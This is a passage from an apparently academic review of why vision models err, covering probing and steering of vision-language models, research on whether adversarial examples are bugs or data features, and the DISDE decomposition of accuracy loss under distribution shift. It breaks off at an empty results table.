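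Demonstrations helped less for altered animals with four or five legs than for those with fewer, which is a milder version of the same limit. Wang and colleagues conclude that demonstrations can select a reliable ability but don't make an unreliable one robust. This matches the lower row of the two-route table, where redirecting the model can't raise its accuracy above $g$.

### Reading the answer from inside the model

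Another approach is to look for the information inside the model instead of relying on its answer. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared VLMs with their own vision encoders on six tasks that need no outside knowledge. In one, a dot marks a point in a picture, and the task is to choose which of four dots in a second picture marks the same point. The VLM got this as a multiple-choice question. For the encoder, the researchers took the candidate whose representation was most similar to that of the marked point.

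These are the results for DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone:

| Task | Encoder read directly | Full VLM | VLM given a blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the same point | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% |
| Matching parts of similar objects | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% |
| Which object is closer | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
| Matching art styles | 67.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% |

On the first two tasks, the full model did worse than it did with no picture. It also chose each answer letter about as often as it did with a blank image, so its answers seem to have come largely from a bias toward certain letters.

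The encoder's weights were identical in both tests, which rules out a weaker encoder as the explanation. Fu and colleagues then checked whether the information was lost after the encoder, but they could still read it from most layers of the language model. Training up to ten extra prompt vectors on 1,000 examples barely helped. They also retrained parts of the model on 5,000 examples per task, adjusting the same number of weights each time. On most tasks, retraining the language model helped more than retraining the encoder or the layer that connects the two.

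So the encoder captured the information, but the model still couldn't use it. A probe (a simple program that reads information from a model's internal activity) can show that a distinction is decodable, but the rest of the model may never have learned to use it. A hint was enough in the peacock case, but the language model needed training for these matching tasks, so its failures on them look more like a missing ability than a suppressed one.

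The comparison also puts the VLM at a slight disadvantage. The researchers gave the encoder test the exact positions of the dots, whereas the VLM had to find them and match each to its letter. That extra work may explain some of the gap. After retraining, the language model did attend more to the marked points. Conversely, a poor result from an encoder probe doesn't prove that the full model will fail. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025) found that the language part of a VLM can largely make up for visual representations that the experimenters had weakened.

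Probes can mislead in studies of counting. El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026), in *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, trained probes on four small VLMs shown images of one to nine objects. Most kinds of probe recovered the true count well, often even when the model's answer was wrong. However, the objects were a fixed size on a white background, so the coloured area grew with their number. A probe could therefore recover the count from the coloured area even if the model had not counted the objects.

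To test whether the information affected the answers, the team pushed one model's internal activity along a direction taken from the probe. On the set of pictures where this helped most, accuracy rose from about 27% to 46%, while random pushes had no effect or lowered it. However, the direction ran from the model's wrong answer to the true one, so the researchers needed the true count to construct it. The push could therefore have worked even if the model had not encoded the true count. The result shows that this kind of activity influences the answer, but it provides little evidence about what information the model already had.

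A cruder test in the same study avoids this problem. The team told each model that its first answer was "definitely wrong", whether or not it was, and asked again, so the prompt gave no information about any particular picture. InternVL2-4B's score rose from 34.6% to 50.9% on one set, while the smaller InternVL2-1B's fell from 26.5% to 23.5%. The larger model seems to have had some counting ability that its first answers didn't show.

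### Steering between knowledge and picture

In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) built an intervention that doesn't need the right answer. Their dataset, Visual CounterFact, has 575 pictures of objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry, and 877 that reverse the usual order of sizes, such as a fly bigger than a strawberry. They asked three VLMs two questions about each picture, such as what colour *this* strawberry is and what colour *most* strawberries are.

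The difference in the model's internal activity between the two questions, averaged over all $D$ pictures, gives a *steering vector* for each layer $l$:

$$S^{l} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\left(h^{l}_{i,\text{this}} - h^{l}_{i,\text{most}}\right)$$

Here $h$ is the activity at the last token of the prompt. Adding $S$ in a few middle-to-late layers makes the model rely more on the picture, and subtracting it makes the model rely more on stored knowledge.

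| Push | Colour answers changed | Size answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| From knowledge to picture | 92.5% | 74.6% |
| From picture to knowledge | 53.4% | 41.7% |

The same vector is used for every picture, so it can't supply the information that this particular strawberry is blue. The model must have got "blue" from the image, so this is better evidence that the ability was available to the model than the push used by El-Shangiti and colleagues.

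The experiment also found the opposite of the peacock error. On "this" questions, the models were right more than 80% of the time even for altered pictures. On "most" questions about colour, their accuracy fell from 84–87% with an ordinary picture to 38–47% with an altered one, because they reported the colour in the picture. So a model can give its prior too little weight as well as too much, and a developer who always steered it towards the picture would make these errors worse.

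Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, traced this conflict to particular attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. They switched off 2.5–4.8% of the heads in five models. When the models were asked for the usual colour, 68–96% of the answers changed to the colour in the picture. When they were asked about the picture, only 0.8–7.5% of the answers changed. In these models, answering from the picture seems to be the default, and answering from memory depends on a small set of heads.

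Lietzow and colleagues studied only cases in which the model had answered both questions correctly, so their sample contains no errors in which the model wrongly relied on memory. Their results therefore don't show whether the same heads cause the peacock error.

Such experiments also need to show that the chosen heads don't simply serve vision in general. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) stopped heads involved in a similar conflict from attending to the image, and accuracy on the POPE object questions didn't change. Removing the image reduced accuracy to 50%, the level of guessing.

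Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, compared ten models' internal activity for blue and yellow bananas. In most models, the activity for the two colours differed about as much when the answer was wrong as when it was right. The gap between the two candidate answers in the final layer predicted success much better than this difference did. This supports their view that the models encode the colour but fail to use it in their answers.

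The causal test copied the model's activity on an ordinary picture into its run on an altered one, and 60–84% of the answers changed from the visible colour to the object's usual colour. This shows where the colour information travels, but it doesn't show what suppresses that information when the model gets the colour wrong. A model that simply reports what it sees would also answer "yellow" after receiving the activity produced by a yellow banana.

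### When an intervention fails

One successful intervention can be informative, but a failed one rules out only that intervention. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues flipped at most 1% of answers from the visible colour to the usual one when they replaced activity at the last token alone, yet Golovanevsky and colleagues steered most answers by intervening at that same position. The two groups used different methods and sometimes different layers. In LLaVA-Next, for instance, the visible colour overtakes the usual one around layer 13, and the steering worked in layers 16 to 19. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also tried steering, in early layers, and improved accuracy by no more than 3.8%. Someone who saw only that result might have concluded that the models had little recoverable ability.

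Changing the picture can help when adding instructions doesn't. *SemVink* (2025) tested VLMs on pictures with words or objects hidden in the overall pattern. Explicit hints in the prompt didn't help, but shrinking the picture did. At full size, hundreds of tokens of repetitive detail seem to have obscured the pattern. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) found that models often attended to the right part of a picture but still answered wrongly. Highlighting the part that the models' own attention had picked out improved their answers without any training or outside help.

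Other aids supply part of the ability being tested. *Give the Model a Finger* (2026) gave VLMs simple tools for marking dots as they counted. One mid-tier model that had previously guessed then counted fifty dots exactly, but most of the others did no better or got worse. The successful model could evidently follow a counting routine once it had somewhere to keep track, but this doesn't show that it could keep track unaided. The other models' failures could equally be due to poor pointing or an inability to count. An aid can also change the answers without improving perception, as when Sun and colleagues drew alignment marks that pushed most models towards answering "same".

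Retraining has the reverse problem. When Fu and colleagues trained the language model on 5,000 matching examples, it improved, but it may have learned either to use information it had always received or to do the task from scratch. The lighter prompt training failed, which makes it less likely that the model already had a suppressed ability, but a different prompt might still have brought it out.

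## Adversarial inputs: flaws in one model or patterns in the data

The previous section covered ways to remove errors, whereas an attacker tries to cause them. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) describes the best-known case, in which researchers added a faint pattern of noise to a photograph of a panda. People couldn't see the difference, but a neural network labelled the new picture a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

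No expectation about pandas seems to explain this error, so it looks like a plain fault. Researchers mostly treated such errors as faults until 2019, when experiments showed that many of them come from real patterns in the data.

### How an attack works

Unlike training, an attack keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the image. To make a network assign the image $x$ to a target class $t$, the attacker looks for

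$$x_{\text{adv}} = \underset{\|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon}{\arg\min}\; L(x', t)$$

The loss $L$ is low when the network gives $t$ a high probability, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest change the attacker allows to any pixel value. The standard method is *projected gradient descent* (PGD). It works out whether raising or lowering each pixel value would reduce the loss, moves each value slightly in that direction, trims any change larger than $\varepsilon$ back to $\varepsilon$, and repeats this 10 or 100 times. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a limit of 8/255 means no value can change by more than 8.

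The changes can be tiny because there are so many of them. CIFAR-10, the collection of small photographs in ten classes that most of these experiments use, has 3,072 values per image. In a network that just adds these values up, with weights that are equal in size but differ in sign, moving every value slightly in the worst direction changes the total 3,072 times as much as moving one value by the same amount. Random changes of that size mostly cancel out, and typically change the total only about $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$ times as much as moving one value. The chosen noise is therefore about 55 times as effective as equally faint random noise. Real networks are more complicated, but Buckner reports that researchers came to blame them for being too linear in much this way.

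This explains how small changes add up, but not why a network should be sensitive to apparently meaningless noise. According to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019), earlier work tended to attribute this sensitivity to the large number of pixel values or to statistical accidents in the training set. If so, a better-trained network could lose the weakness without losing accuracy. But networks often misclassified adversarial images made for another network with a different design and training data, sometimes giving them the same wrong label. This is hard to explain by accidents, because separate networks shouldn't share many of them.

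### Useful patterns that people do not notice

Ilyas and colleagues proposed that the networks share real patterns instead. They define a *feature* as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is *useful* if it correlates with the class:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho, \qquad \rho > 0$$

It is *robustly useful* if it still does so after the worst change $\delta$ from a permitted set $\Delta$:

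$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta}\, y \cdot f(x + \delta)\Big] \ge \gamma, \qquad \gamma > 0$$

A *non-robust feature* is useful but fails the second test. Human perception affects the formulas only through the choice of $\Delta$, which testers usually limit to changes that people won't notice.

Suppose a classifier has two independent measurements of each picture, both with Gaussian noise. The coarse one averages +10 for cats and −10 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 10. The fine one averages +0.1 for cats and −0.1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.05. An attacker can shift each measurement by 0.2.

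| Measurements used | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse only | 84.1% | 83.6% |
| Fine only | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Both, combined by Bayes' rule | 98.7% | 8.8% |

The fine measurement is a non-robust feature, because the attack changes its correlation with the class from 0.89 to −0.89. The coarse measurement's correlation barely changes, from 0.71 to 0.69. The classifier in the third row isn't faulty, since no classifier can be more accurate on ordinary pictures, but the attack still makes it wrong more than 90% of the time. A developer who used only the coarse measurement to resist this attack would lose nearly 15 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary pictures.

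Accuracy and robustness don't always trade off. Ilyas and colleagues also describe a task in which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, but ordinary training produces a less robust one. In that case, the lower robustness is partly due to the training method.

### Learning from labels that look wrong

To test whether networks use such features, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets in which every label looks wrong, using photographs from CIFAR-10 and a simplified version of ImageNet. They chose a target class for each photograph, altered the photograph slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and recorded the target as the label. They then trained a new network on each set alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

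| Training set | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Normal photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with random target classes | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with targets fixed by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the best evidence, even though its scores are the lowest. When the targets are random, the attack may leave slight traces of robust features from the target class, and the new network could learn from those. Under a fixed rule, every cat might have the label "deer", so a network that learned from visible shapes would classify normal cats as deer and score close to 0. Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10, so to reach 43.7% the network must have learned from the patterns that the attack changed, and those patterns must also occur in normal photographs.

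These errors fit the definition of a prior mismatch because the attacker breaks a pattern that holds in the training data. The three-legged peacock also breaks such a pattern, but people can see the extra leg.

Ilyas and colleagues also tried removing the non-robust features. They took a network that had undergone *adversarial training*, which means learning from adversarial images with their correct labels, and rebuilt the photographs to keep mainly the features it used. Ordinary training on the rebuilt photographs produced a network with some resistance to attack. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated this and found the resistance was limited. With changes of up to 3/255, the new network was right 42.2% of the time, compared with 3.7% for an ordinary network. At 8/255 its accuracy was only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially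 trained network. The training data clearly matter, but filtering them did not come close to eliminating the vulnerability to attack.

### Attacks that work on only one network

Some people took the title of Ilyas and colleagues' paper to mean that adversarial inputs never come from bugs. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that they can. He trained ten extra networks of the same design as the one under attack, each from a different random start, and changed the attacker's goal to

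$$L(f, x', t) + \mathbb{E}_i\big[L(f_i, x', y)\big]$$

The first term rewards a change that makes the attacked network $f$ predict the target class, and the second rewards a change that leaves the other networks $f_i$ predicting the true class $y$. The search therefore avoids patterns that all the networks have learned and looks for weaknesses that only $f$ has.

| Result (changes of up to 8/255) | Standard attack | Nakkiran's attack |
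|---|---|---|
| Fools the attacked network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Fools a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Correct answers after training on the altered images | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Answers that follow the wrong labels on the visible content | 40.4% | 75.9% |

The last two rows come from repeating the fixed-rule experiment. A network trained on Nakkiran's altered images learned little except that pictures of cats have the label "deer". The images contained almost nothing from which a network could learn about normal photographs.

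The standard attack did worse here than in the original experiment. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, say that networks trained on their fixed-rule images learned the hidden patterns better than the visible ones. In this table the visible content had more influence, 40.4% against 23.7%. When Nakkiran limited the overall size of the change instead of the change to each pixel, the hidden patterns had more influence, but only by 33.2% to 27.3%. So networks can learn non-robust features when visible ones are present, but which have more influence depends on the attack used to make the images.

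Nakkiran also built a task that, he argues, has no non-robust features. Each image is almost entirely black or almost entirely white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. Nakkiran trained a standard network on 10,000 of these images until it matched 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 then flipped its answer on almost every test image. Stopping the training after one pass through the data gave a robust network, so memorising wrong labels had caused the weakness.

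He also called the formal definition of a non-robust feature "vacuous". Adding a term that is 0 on every natural image but large on images right next to them makes a robust feature, such as overall brightness, non-robust without making it less useful. By the definition, then, every dataset has non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge a related gap and rely on the experiment to fill it. If the attack had changed only a useless added term, a network trained on the fixed-rule images would have associated the useful part with the wrong label and failed on normal photographs.

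The two sides disagree less than the papers' titles suggest. Engstrom and colleagues write that they never meant to deny that adversarial inputs can be bugs, only to claim that fixing the bugs won't remove the errors that come from useful features. They also take Nakkiran's result as support, because networks didn't learn useful features from the images that failed to fool other networks.

### Measuring which kind an image is

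Crawford and colleagues turned this link into a measurement. They use the term *adversarial bug* for an adversarial input that exploits a blind spot of one trained network and no pattern in the data. To test an image, they

1. train four networks with the same design and data as the attacked one, but from different random starts, and average their output probabilities to get $\tilde f$;
2. measure how far this average moves between the original image and the altered one, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical;
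3. divide by $\rho$, the average distance between ordinary images of the original class and ordinary images of the target class.

$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x_{\text{src}}) \,\|\, \tilde f(x_{\text{adv}})\big)}{\rho}$$

A value of 1 means the alteration changed the group's output as much as swapping the image for a real one of the target class would. A value near 0 means the group's output hardly changed, so the error is specific to the attacked network. If the output changed by 0.04 and the outputs for a typical cat and a typical deer were 0.8 apart, the value would be 0.05. The third step matters because confident networks produce larger distances for any pair of classes.

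Crawford and colleagues checked the metric against another sign of a real pattern. The network had been trained on randomly flipped, cropped, slightly rotated and recoloured images, which encourages it to use features that survive such changes. When the researchers applied the same changes to standard adversarial images, 95.1% kept the target label. Of the images made with Nakkiran's method, only 3.9% kept it and 85.7% went back to the true label. Testers can therefore use these changes as an easy check on a suspicious error, provided that the network's training included them. However, the researchers compared a standard attack with one designed to produce bugs, so testers can infer little from it about images with intermediate values of the metric.

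They then measured the images that standard attacks produce. The table counts a successful attack as a bug if its value is below 0.10.

| Largest change | Ordinary network: accuracy under attack | Ordinary network: bugs | Adversarially trained network: accuracy under attack | Adversarially trained network: bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | – | – |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | – | – |
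| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 78.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 61.6% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 14.2% | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 1.4% | 3.5% |

Most of the weakest successful attacks on the ordinary network exploited bugs, and almost none of the strongest did. Exploiting a bug seems to need a smaller change than altering the useful features, but PGD alters those features once an attack is strong enough. The percentages cover only successful attacks, which were far more common at 3/255 than at 1/255, so the total number of attacks that exploited bugs first rose and then fell as attack strength increased.

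The distinction also helps in choosing a repair, because *sharpness-aware minimization* worked mainly on bugs. This method trains a network so that small changes to its weights don't raise the loss much. At 1/255 it cut the share of bugs from 64.3% to 27.8% and raised accuracy under attack from 66.5% to 79.1%. The size of change needed to alter the useful features stayed at about 0.013 per pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.051 for an adversarially trained network. A developer whose network fails mainly because of non-robust features would therefore gain little from sharpness-aware minimization.

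The metric assumes that networks trained from different random starts end up with similar boundaries between classes. Crawford and colleagues cite evidence of this for convolutional networks but warn that the assumption won't hold where results vary a lot between training runs. If only one of five networks learns a real pattern, an attack on that pattern will look like a bug. Crawford and colleagues also expect a continuous range between the two kinds, so the cutoff of 0.10 is chosen for convenience.

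A more basic limit is that the five networks share a design and a training set. As with the retrained copies of PredNet, an error they all make could come from the design or the training set, so a high value doesn't prove the attack used a real pattern. Even the weakness in Nakkiran's black and white images might get a high value if every network memorised the same wrong labels.

### Features that share space

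A third account is that the weakness comes from how networks store features. A layer's activity is a list of numbers, and the layer represents each feature as a direction in the space of such lists. A layer with 20 numbers can have only 20 directions at right angles to one another. It can represent many more features if their directions overlap slightly, which researchers call *superposition*. The overlap usually does little harm because an ordinary image activates only a few features.

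If each direction $v$ has length 1, the signal that the network reads for feature $j$ from the activity $h$ is

$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_j^\top v_i)$$

Here $a_j$ is the feature's own activity, and the sum is interference from the other features. Suppose 50 other features each overlap with the "gibbon" direction by 0.2. An attacker who raises the activity of each by 0.1 adds $50 \times 0.1 \times 0.2 = 1$ to the gibbon signal without making the picture any more like a gibbon.

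*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) tested this in toy networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. When the features were rarer, the networks packed in more of them and generally became easier to attack. Adversarial training, in turn, reduced the number of features that a network packed in.

The evidence from ResNet18, a standard image classifier, is less direct. Nobody can yet set the amount of superposition in a real network, so Gorton and Lewis could test only whether robustness affects it. They trained *sparse autoencoders*, which rebuild a layer's activity from a few features at a time, and found that the activity of more robust networks was easier to rebuild. Less superposition would explain this, but adversarial training may simplify a network's activity in some other way. In a second test, PGD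 attacks raised the number of active features in the last stage from about 126 to 351, as the account predicts, but a weaker one-step attack raised it only to 128.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, predicted the attacks themselves. In an artificial task, they used the overlaps between directions to calculate the most effective change to the input, then compared it with the change PGD found. The similarity was between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match and random changes score 0. When each class had room for its own direction, all 1,000 attack attempts failed.

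Stevinson and colleagues found the same structure in vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10. When the network had to compress the ten classes into two numbers, the overlaps predicted the attack's side effects on other classes with a correlation of 0.89, compared with only 0.16 when it could use ten numbers. The two-number network was also a poor classifier, with 58.7% accuracy on normal photographs against 89.3% for the ten-number network, so the explanation fit best in the less realistic case. However, in networks without a bottleneck, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79 with strong *weight decay*, a common training method that penalises large weights. They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but that other causes can also do so.

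It is hard to say whether this kind of error is a fault. Superposition relies on the assumption that few features are active at once, which fits natural images but not adversarial ones. In that sense the error is a prior mismatch, and the prior is built into how the network stores information. Like the observer that shrinks its speed estimates, the network does well on average in exchange for large errors in unusual cases. Gorton and Lewis point out that if superposition is the main cause of these errors, making networks robust would mean giving up some of the capacity that superposition provides.

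However, nothing in the data links those 50 features to gibbons. The overlaps may be an accident of one training run. In Stevinson and colleagues' artificial task, when the inputs were uncorrelated, networks arranged their features differently and only 5% of attacks transferred between them. When correlations in the data forced nearly the same arrangement on every network, 98% transferred. Under Crawford and colleagues' metric, attacks in the first case would probably count as bugs and attacks in the second as patterns in the data, although the mechanism is the same. Accidental overlaps are a fault in one trained network, but overlaps that the data and limited capacity force on every network are better described as a drawback of the design.

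### Signal, noise and artifacts

The experiment with wrong labels shows that non-robust features can predict the class of new photographs. Buckner warns against concluding that these features must be properties of the things photographed. An *artifact*, which measurement or analysis introduces, can also be a reliable predictor, unlike noise.

A non-robust feature could be a reliable by-product of the way networks process images, similar to lens flare in a photograph. A viewer can use the flare to judge where the light source is and how bright it is, but its shape depends partly on the lens, and nothing of that shape exists in the scene. The Gibbs phenomenon is another example. When engineers approximate a signal with a sudden jump by adding up smooth waves, the approximation overshoots near the jump. The overshoot shows accurately where the jump is but gives the wrong value for the signal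 there.

A feature could also be real but invisible to people. Many birds have an extra type of colour receptor and can see contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to us. Similarly, a feature isn't necessarily an artifact just because it makes no sense to people.

Buckner argues that the verdict also depends on what someone wants the feature for. Lens flare normally spoils a shot, but the director J.J. Abrams wanted it in *Star Trek*, where one fan counted 721 flares. Similarly, an imperceptible texture that helps to sort photographs may be welcome in a program that organises a photo library. A car that reads stop signs is another matter, because someone can put stickers on a sign that make a classifier read it as a yield sign. (Vehicle safety standards on functional insufficiency leave such deliberate attacks out.)

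Buckner therefore calls for a theory of artifacts in deep learning. Researchers would first classify these features and trace each type to the design choices that produce it. They have already traced the checkerboard patterns in some generated images to the spacing of one of the network's operations, and changing that operation removes them. They would also look for the same feature with quite different methods, since an artifact of one method shouldn't appear in the others. By this standard, Crawford and colleagues' test is narrow because it varies only the random start. Ilyas and colleagues' comparison of five network designs is broader, but all five were image classifiers that learned from the same kind of data.

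Buckner also suggests testing patterns by intervening on them. If a network predicts how a protein folds from a pattern that chemists don't understand, and changing that pattern changes the fold, the pattern is unlikely to be an artifact. This test is harder to apply to photographs. Adding a "deer" texture to a picture of a cat changes the network's answer but does nothing to the cat, and repainting the cat's visible stripes would have the same result.

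### Whether people can see what the network sees

If an adversarial image really resembles its target class, people might be able to see the resemblance. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) tested this in eight experiments, mostly with about 200 people each. Many of the images were "fooling" images, which look like abstract patterns or television static but are confidently labeled by a network as objects such as a bagel. Participants usually had to guess the machine's label. When the alternative was a random label from the same set, they chose the machine's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

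Zhou and Firestone suggest that the network's answer is less strange than it seems. People can say that a cloud looks like a dog without thinking that it is one. A classifier has to pick a label from its list, so it may output "bagel" for a golden blob only because it has no label for things that look somewhat like a bagel. If so, the error is partly due to the test, since a meaningless pattern has no correct label.

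Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and found much weaker agreement. In the two experiments with 48 labels to choose from, Zhou and Firestone had reported that about 90% of participants agreed with the machine at above-chance rates. But matching the machine on just two of the 48 images counted as above-chance agreement, and by that method about 45% of participants guessing at random would also have agreed. The average participant matched the machine on about 10% of the images, compared with 2% expected from guessing, and none of the 335 matched it on half of them. Some of the matches were also easy because the image looks like its label, as with one labelled "chainlink fence".

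Dujmović and colleagues supported this reading with new experiments that offered people four labels for each of ten images. When the alternatives were random, people chose the network's label 49.8% of the time. When the alternatives shared an obvious feature of the image, such as an orange curve that could belong to a volcano, a lighter or a table lamp, the figure fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. The network had chosen from all 1,000 labels with more than 99% confidence. People seem to have ruled out labels by colour or rough shape, which is a much weaker skill than recognising what the network recognised.

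Another test used images that ten different networks classified with high confidence and high agreement. If networks agree because they detect something people can also see, people should have chosen the networks' labels more often on these images. When choosing between competing labels, people picked the networks' answer slightly less often than chance. On newly made static images, they agreed with the networks exactly at chance.

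Most of these experiments left out images like the panda, so they don't settle the question for such images. Zhou and Firestone doubt that anyone could see a gibbon in the panda image because of the limits of the eye. Some of the changes are too small to alter a single pixel on a screen. Dujmović and colleagues reply that eyesight can't be the main explanation, because networks also fail on changes that people see easily, such as a new colour or pose. These points can both be true, since they concern different kinds of attack.

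There is some evidence that subtle changes affect people too. Dujmović and colleagues describe an experiment by Elsayed and colleagues in which people saw altered photographs for about 70 milliseconds. Their accuracy fell by less than 10%, and they were slightly more likely to see a cat as a dog when the photograph had been altered to make networks answer "dog". *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) also reports an influence on people. Some non-robust features may therefore be patterns that people use too, but much less than networks do.

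Asking people to guess an adversarial image's target class is a poor way to tell a flaw in one network from a pattern in the data. If people can name the class, the image probably resembles it in some way, but if they can't, the network may have a flaw or may be using a real pattern that people don't notice. Comparing retrained copies of the network is a more direct test.

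## Splitting a loss of accuracy under distribution shift into its causes

When a model moves to a new city, hospital or season, many things change at once, and at first the developer may have only a lower score. Suppose a pedestrian detector is wrong on 7.5% of pictures in testing and 47.5% in use. The new pictures may contain more of the cases the detector already got wrong, or things that were never in its training data. The right answer for the same kind of picture may also have changed. These causes need different repairs, but the developer can't distinguish them using the score alone.

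### Changes in the inputs and changes in the answers

Researchers usually separate two kinds of distribution shift. A *covariate shift* changes $P(X)$, the distribution of inputs, but the right answer for any given input stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a move from day to night. A *concept shift* changes $P(Y \mid X)$, the distribution of right answers for a given input, while the inputs stay the same.

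The best answer for a picture can depend on where it was taken. A dim upright shape at the roadside might usually be a post in one city and a pedestrian in another, and the picture alone doesn't show which it is. The right answer can also change when annotators adopt a new rule, such as counting cyclists as pedestrians.

Real shifts mix the two. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of object detection, adds changes of context, such as cars in a car park rather than on a street, and warns that the causes interact.

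### Comparing errors on shared inputs

An obvious way to separate the causes is to change the inputs first and the answers second, and measure how much the error rises at each step. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, write the total rise as a sum of these two terms. But the first step requires the model's error on the new inputs under the old answers, which nobody can measure for snow if the training data contain no snow.

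Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, avoid this problem by comparing the answers only on inputs that occur in both sets of data. Their method is called DISDE, short for "distribution shift decomposition". Let $P$ be the training distribution and $Q$ the deployment distribution, and let $R_P(x)$ and $R_Q(x)$ be the model's average error on input $x$ in each. With a *shared distribution* $S$ of inputs common to both, the rise in error is

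$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_P] - \mathbb{E}_P[R_P]}_{\text{known hard cases}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q - R_P]}_{\text{changed relation}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q] - \mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]}_{\text{unfamiliar input}}$$

The intermediate averages cancel, so the three terms always add up to the whole rise. For the shared distribution, Cai and colleagues use

$$s(x) \propto \frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x) + q(x)}$$

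which is large only where both $p$ and $q$ are large. They note that other formulas would also work and led to similar conclusions in their tests.

Nobody can estimate $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ directly for data as complex as photographs, so Cai and colleagues train an *auxiliary domain classifier* to predict whether an input came from training or deployment. With equal numbers of each, its ideal output is $\pi(x) = q(x)/(p(x)+q(x))$, the probability that the input came from deployment. Weighting each training input by $\pi(x)$ and each deployment input by $1 - \pi(x)$ turns both sets into samples from $S$. Inputs whose source the classifier can identify with certainty get zero weight. The method needs some labelled deployment data, but far less than training a new model would.

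### Day, dusk and snow

Suppose the pedestrian detector has these error rates:

| Condition | Share of training | Error in training | Share of deployment | Error in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 90% | 5% | 0% | – |
| Dusk | 10% | 30% | 50% | 35% |
| Snow | 0% | – | 50% | 60% |

The overall error is $0.9 \times 5 + 0.1 \times 30 = 7.5\%$ in training and $0.5 \times 35 + 0.5 \times 60 = 47.5\%$ in deployment, a rise of 40 points.

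Take 1,000 pictures from each set and let the domain classifier see only the condition. Every day picture comes from training and every snow picture from deployment, so both drop out. Of the 600 dusk pictures, 500 come from deployment, so the classifier gives each of them a probability of 83%. The shared distribution is therefore all dusk, and the split is

- known hard cases: $30 - 7.5 = 22.5$ points
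- changed relation: $35 - 30 = 5$ points
- unfamiliar input: $47.5 - 35 = 12.5$ points

The 22.5 points come from a weakness the detector already had in training. It was wrong on 30% of dusk pictures even then, but dusk was too rare to affect the average much. A developer could have found this before deployment by scoring dusk pictures separately. The detector may lack an ability, or it may have had too few dusk pictures to learn from.

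The 5 points attributed to the changed relation are the most direct sign of a prior mismatch, because a link between pictures and answers that held in training holds less well in use. But if the annotators changed their rules, the model may not have got worse, and some test items may be invalid.

The 12.5 points of accuracy lost to unfamiliar input don't show which explanation is more likely. The detector may be applying an expectation learned from clear roads, such as that pedestrians look darker than the road. Or it may be unable to pick out a person against falling snow. Some of the pictures may also be unreadable even to people.

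DISDE can't distinguish between these explanations because it uses only the inputs and the errors. Two detectors with the same error rates in this table would get the same split even if one's errors came from a learned prior and the other's from a missing ability. A fogged lens would also count as unfamiliar input, although it is a sensor fault. Finding the mechanism requires interventions such as changing the prompt or the model's internal activity, as researchers did with VLMs.

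The terms also don't measure how much a repair would reduce the error. Cutting the snow error from 60% to 5% would lower the overall error by 27.5 points, which is more than the 12.5 points in the unfamiliar-input term, because that term counts only how much worse snow is than dusk.

### Tests with a known cause

Cai and colleagues tested DISDE on models that predict from census data whether someone has a job. They had created the shifts themselves, so they knew the correct diagnosis.

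| Shift | Known hard cases | Changed relation | Unfamiliar input | Repair | Accuracy on new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
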